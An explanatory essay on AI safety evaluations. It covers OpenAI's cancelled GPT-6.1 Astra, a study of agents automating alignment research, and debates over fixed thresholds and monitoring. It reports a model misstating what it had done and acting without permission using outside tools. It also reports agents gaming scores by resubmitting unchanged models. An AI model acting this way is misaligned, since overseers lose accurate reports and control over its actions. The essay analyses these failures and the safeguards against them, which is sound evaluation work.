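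The clearest example of a model failing is GPT-6.1 Astra, whose release OpenAI cancelled in September. thezvi quotes a Wall Street Journal interview in which Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had done worse than GPT-6 Astra in two areas. It was not always honest about what it had done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking for permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe. The test results affected a release decision, which is a point in favour of OpenAI's process. But the reason Jain gave was a comparison with the previous model, and this doesn't establish what level of deception would have been acceptable.

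OpenAI hopes to put the same base model through more reinforcement learning and use it for later versions of GPT-6. This retry is reasonable if the new training addresses the causes of the earlier failure. A later pass would be more convincing if OpenAI published how many versions it had tested and used evaluations that had played no part in the retraining. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, another before public release, and stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. Separate reviews help, but if they all use the same tests, a model that has learned those tests will pass every review.

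### Keeping evaluations apart from automated research

Separation matters more when AI agents do the retraining, because they can make hundreds of attempts. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in small open models, including deception and compliance with harmful requests. For each kind, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, tried each for about 30 minutes on one processor, and used the scores to plan the next. Most searches covered 150 to 220 methods.

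The agents optimized three to five benchmarks for each kind of misbehaviour, and the study had several safeguards to keep the scores honest:

- A separate program scored the trained models, and the agents never saw the test examples.
- The operating system blocked access to a further held-out benchmark, which the instructions never mentioned.
- Each agent had to describe its method in writing before seeing the result, and could not change the description afterwards.
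- A monitor read the code and rejected methods that used evaluation data or copied a stronger model.
- A method failed if it clearly reduced the model's general abilities.

The method with the highest optimization score beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark for all ten kinds of misbehaviour. To choose which method to test further, Chen and colleagues picked the leading method with the best held-out score. They point out that this made the held-out benchmark a selection set for this choice, so they kept a final test, Petri, whose scores they did not use to select anything in these runs. Petri is an automated auditor that simulates conversations meant to provoke misbehaviour. On Petri, the chosen methods did better than the untrained model for almost every kind of misbehaviour and length of conversation.

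This is good evidence that the improvements were real, but not that they were as large as reported. Chen and colleagues say the agents' best score is biased upward because it is the highest of roughly 150. They compared it with ideas from 28 human researchers, but don't treat the comparison as a direct contest because the researchers could not revise their proposals after seeing results.

The agents also resubmitted unchanged models in the hope of a luckier score. Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and 26 of the 39 were of this kind. One agent called it "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Resubmitting was the only form of cheating that reached the top three of a leaderboard, and none of these attempts became a reported result. Keeping only each model's first score, or averaging all its scores, would have removed the incentive.

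The protection was weaker in two further experiments because both optimized Petri scores directly, so Petri was no longer an independent test. One used Claude Sonnet 5 to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, and the other used agents to improve open models with 32 and 72 billion parameters. The early Opus version closed 65% of the gap to a perfect Petri score, compared with 72% for the released model, but a flaw in Petri could have inflated the 65%. Anthropic adds that evaluations like Petri are only proxies for real-world misbehaviour, and that the study did not test whether the improvements survive further reinforcement learning.

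### Fixed thresholds and judgment

One can reasonably argue for leaving safety decisions to judgment. Tests written in advance can miss new kinds of failure, as happened with OpenAI's long-running model. If passing the tests had been the only requirement, that model would have stayed in use after people saw it misbehave. New capabilities can also make an old test irrelevant, and a strict threshold can reject a model for a trivial reason. In discussing safety cases, OpenAI's guidelines also say that each new level of capability brings complexity that is hard to anticipate.

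These are good reasons to let people stop a model that has passed, but much weaker reasons to let them release one that has failed. If a test passes 5% of inadequate models, reviewers who can only block releases will keep the error at 5% or lower. If they can also excuse failures, and wrongly excuse one in ten of the inadequate models that fail, the error rises to 14.5%. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's leaders can approve or reject an internal safety group's recommendations, with oversight from a board committee, so they have discretion both to block a model that has passed and to release one that has failed.

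A developer who thinks a threshold is wrong can change it for the next version, publish the reason, and test against the new threshold with fresh cases. This keeps most of the flexibility but takes time, and commercial pressure is strongest against delay. OpenAI has cited the competitive disadvantage of pausing its training in September as a reason for common standards, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

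In that proposal, from 30 November, OpenAI suggests requiring all developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before their models pass agreed capability levels. Developers would first have to show that they can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. One measure of capability would be perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next piece of text. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories. It adds that outsiders can't verify OpenAI's published values, and that the proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits.
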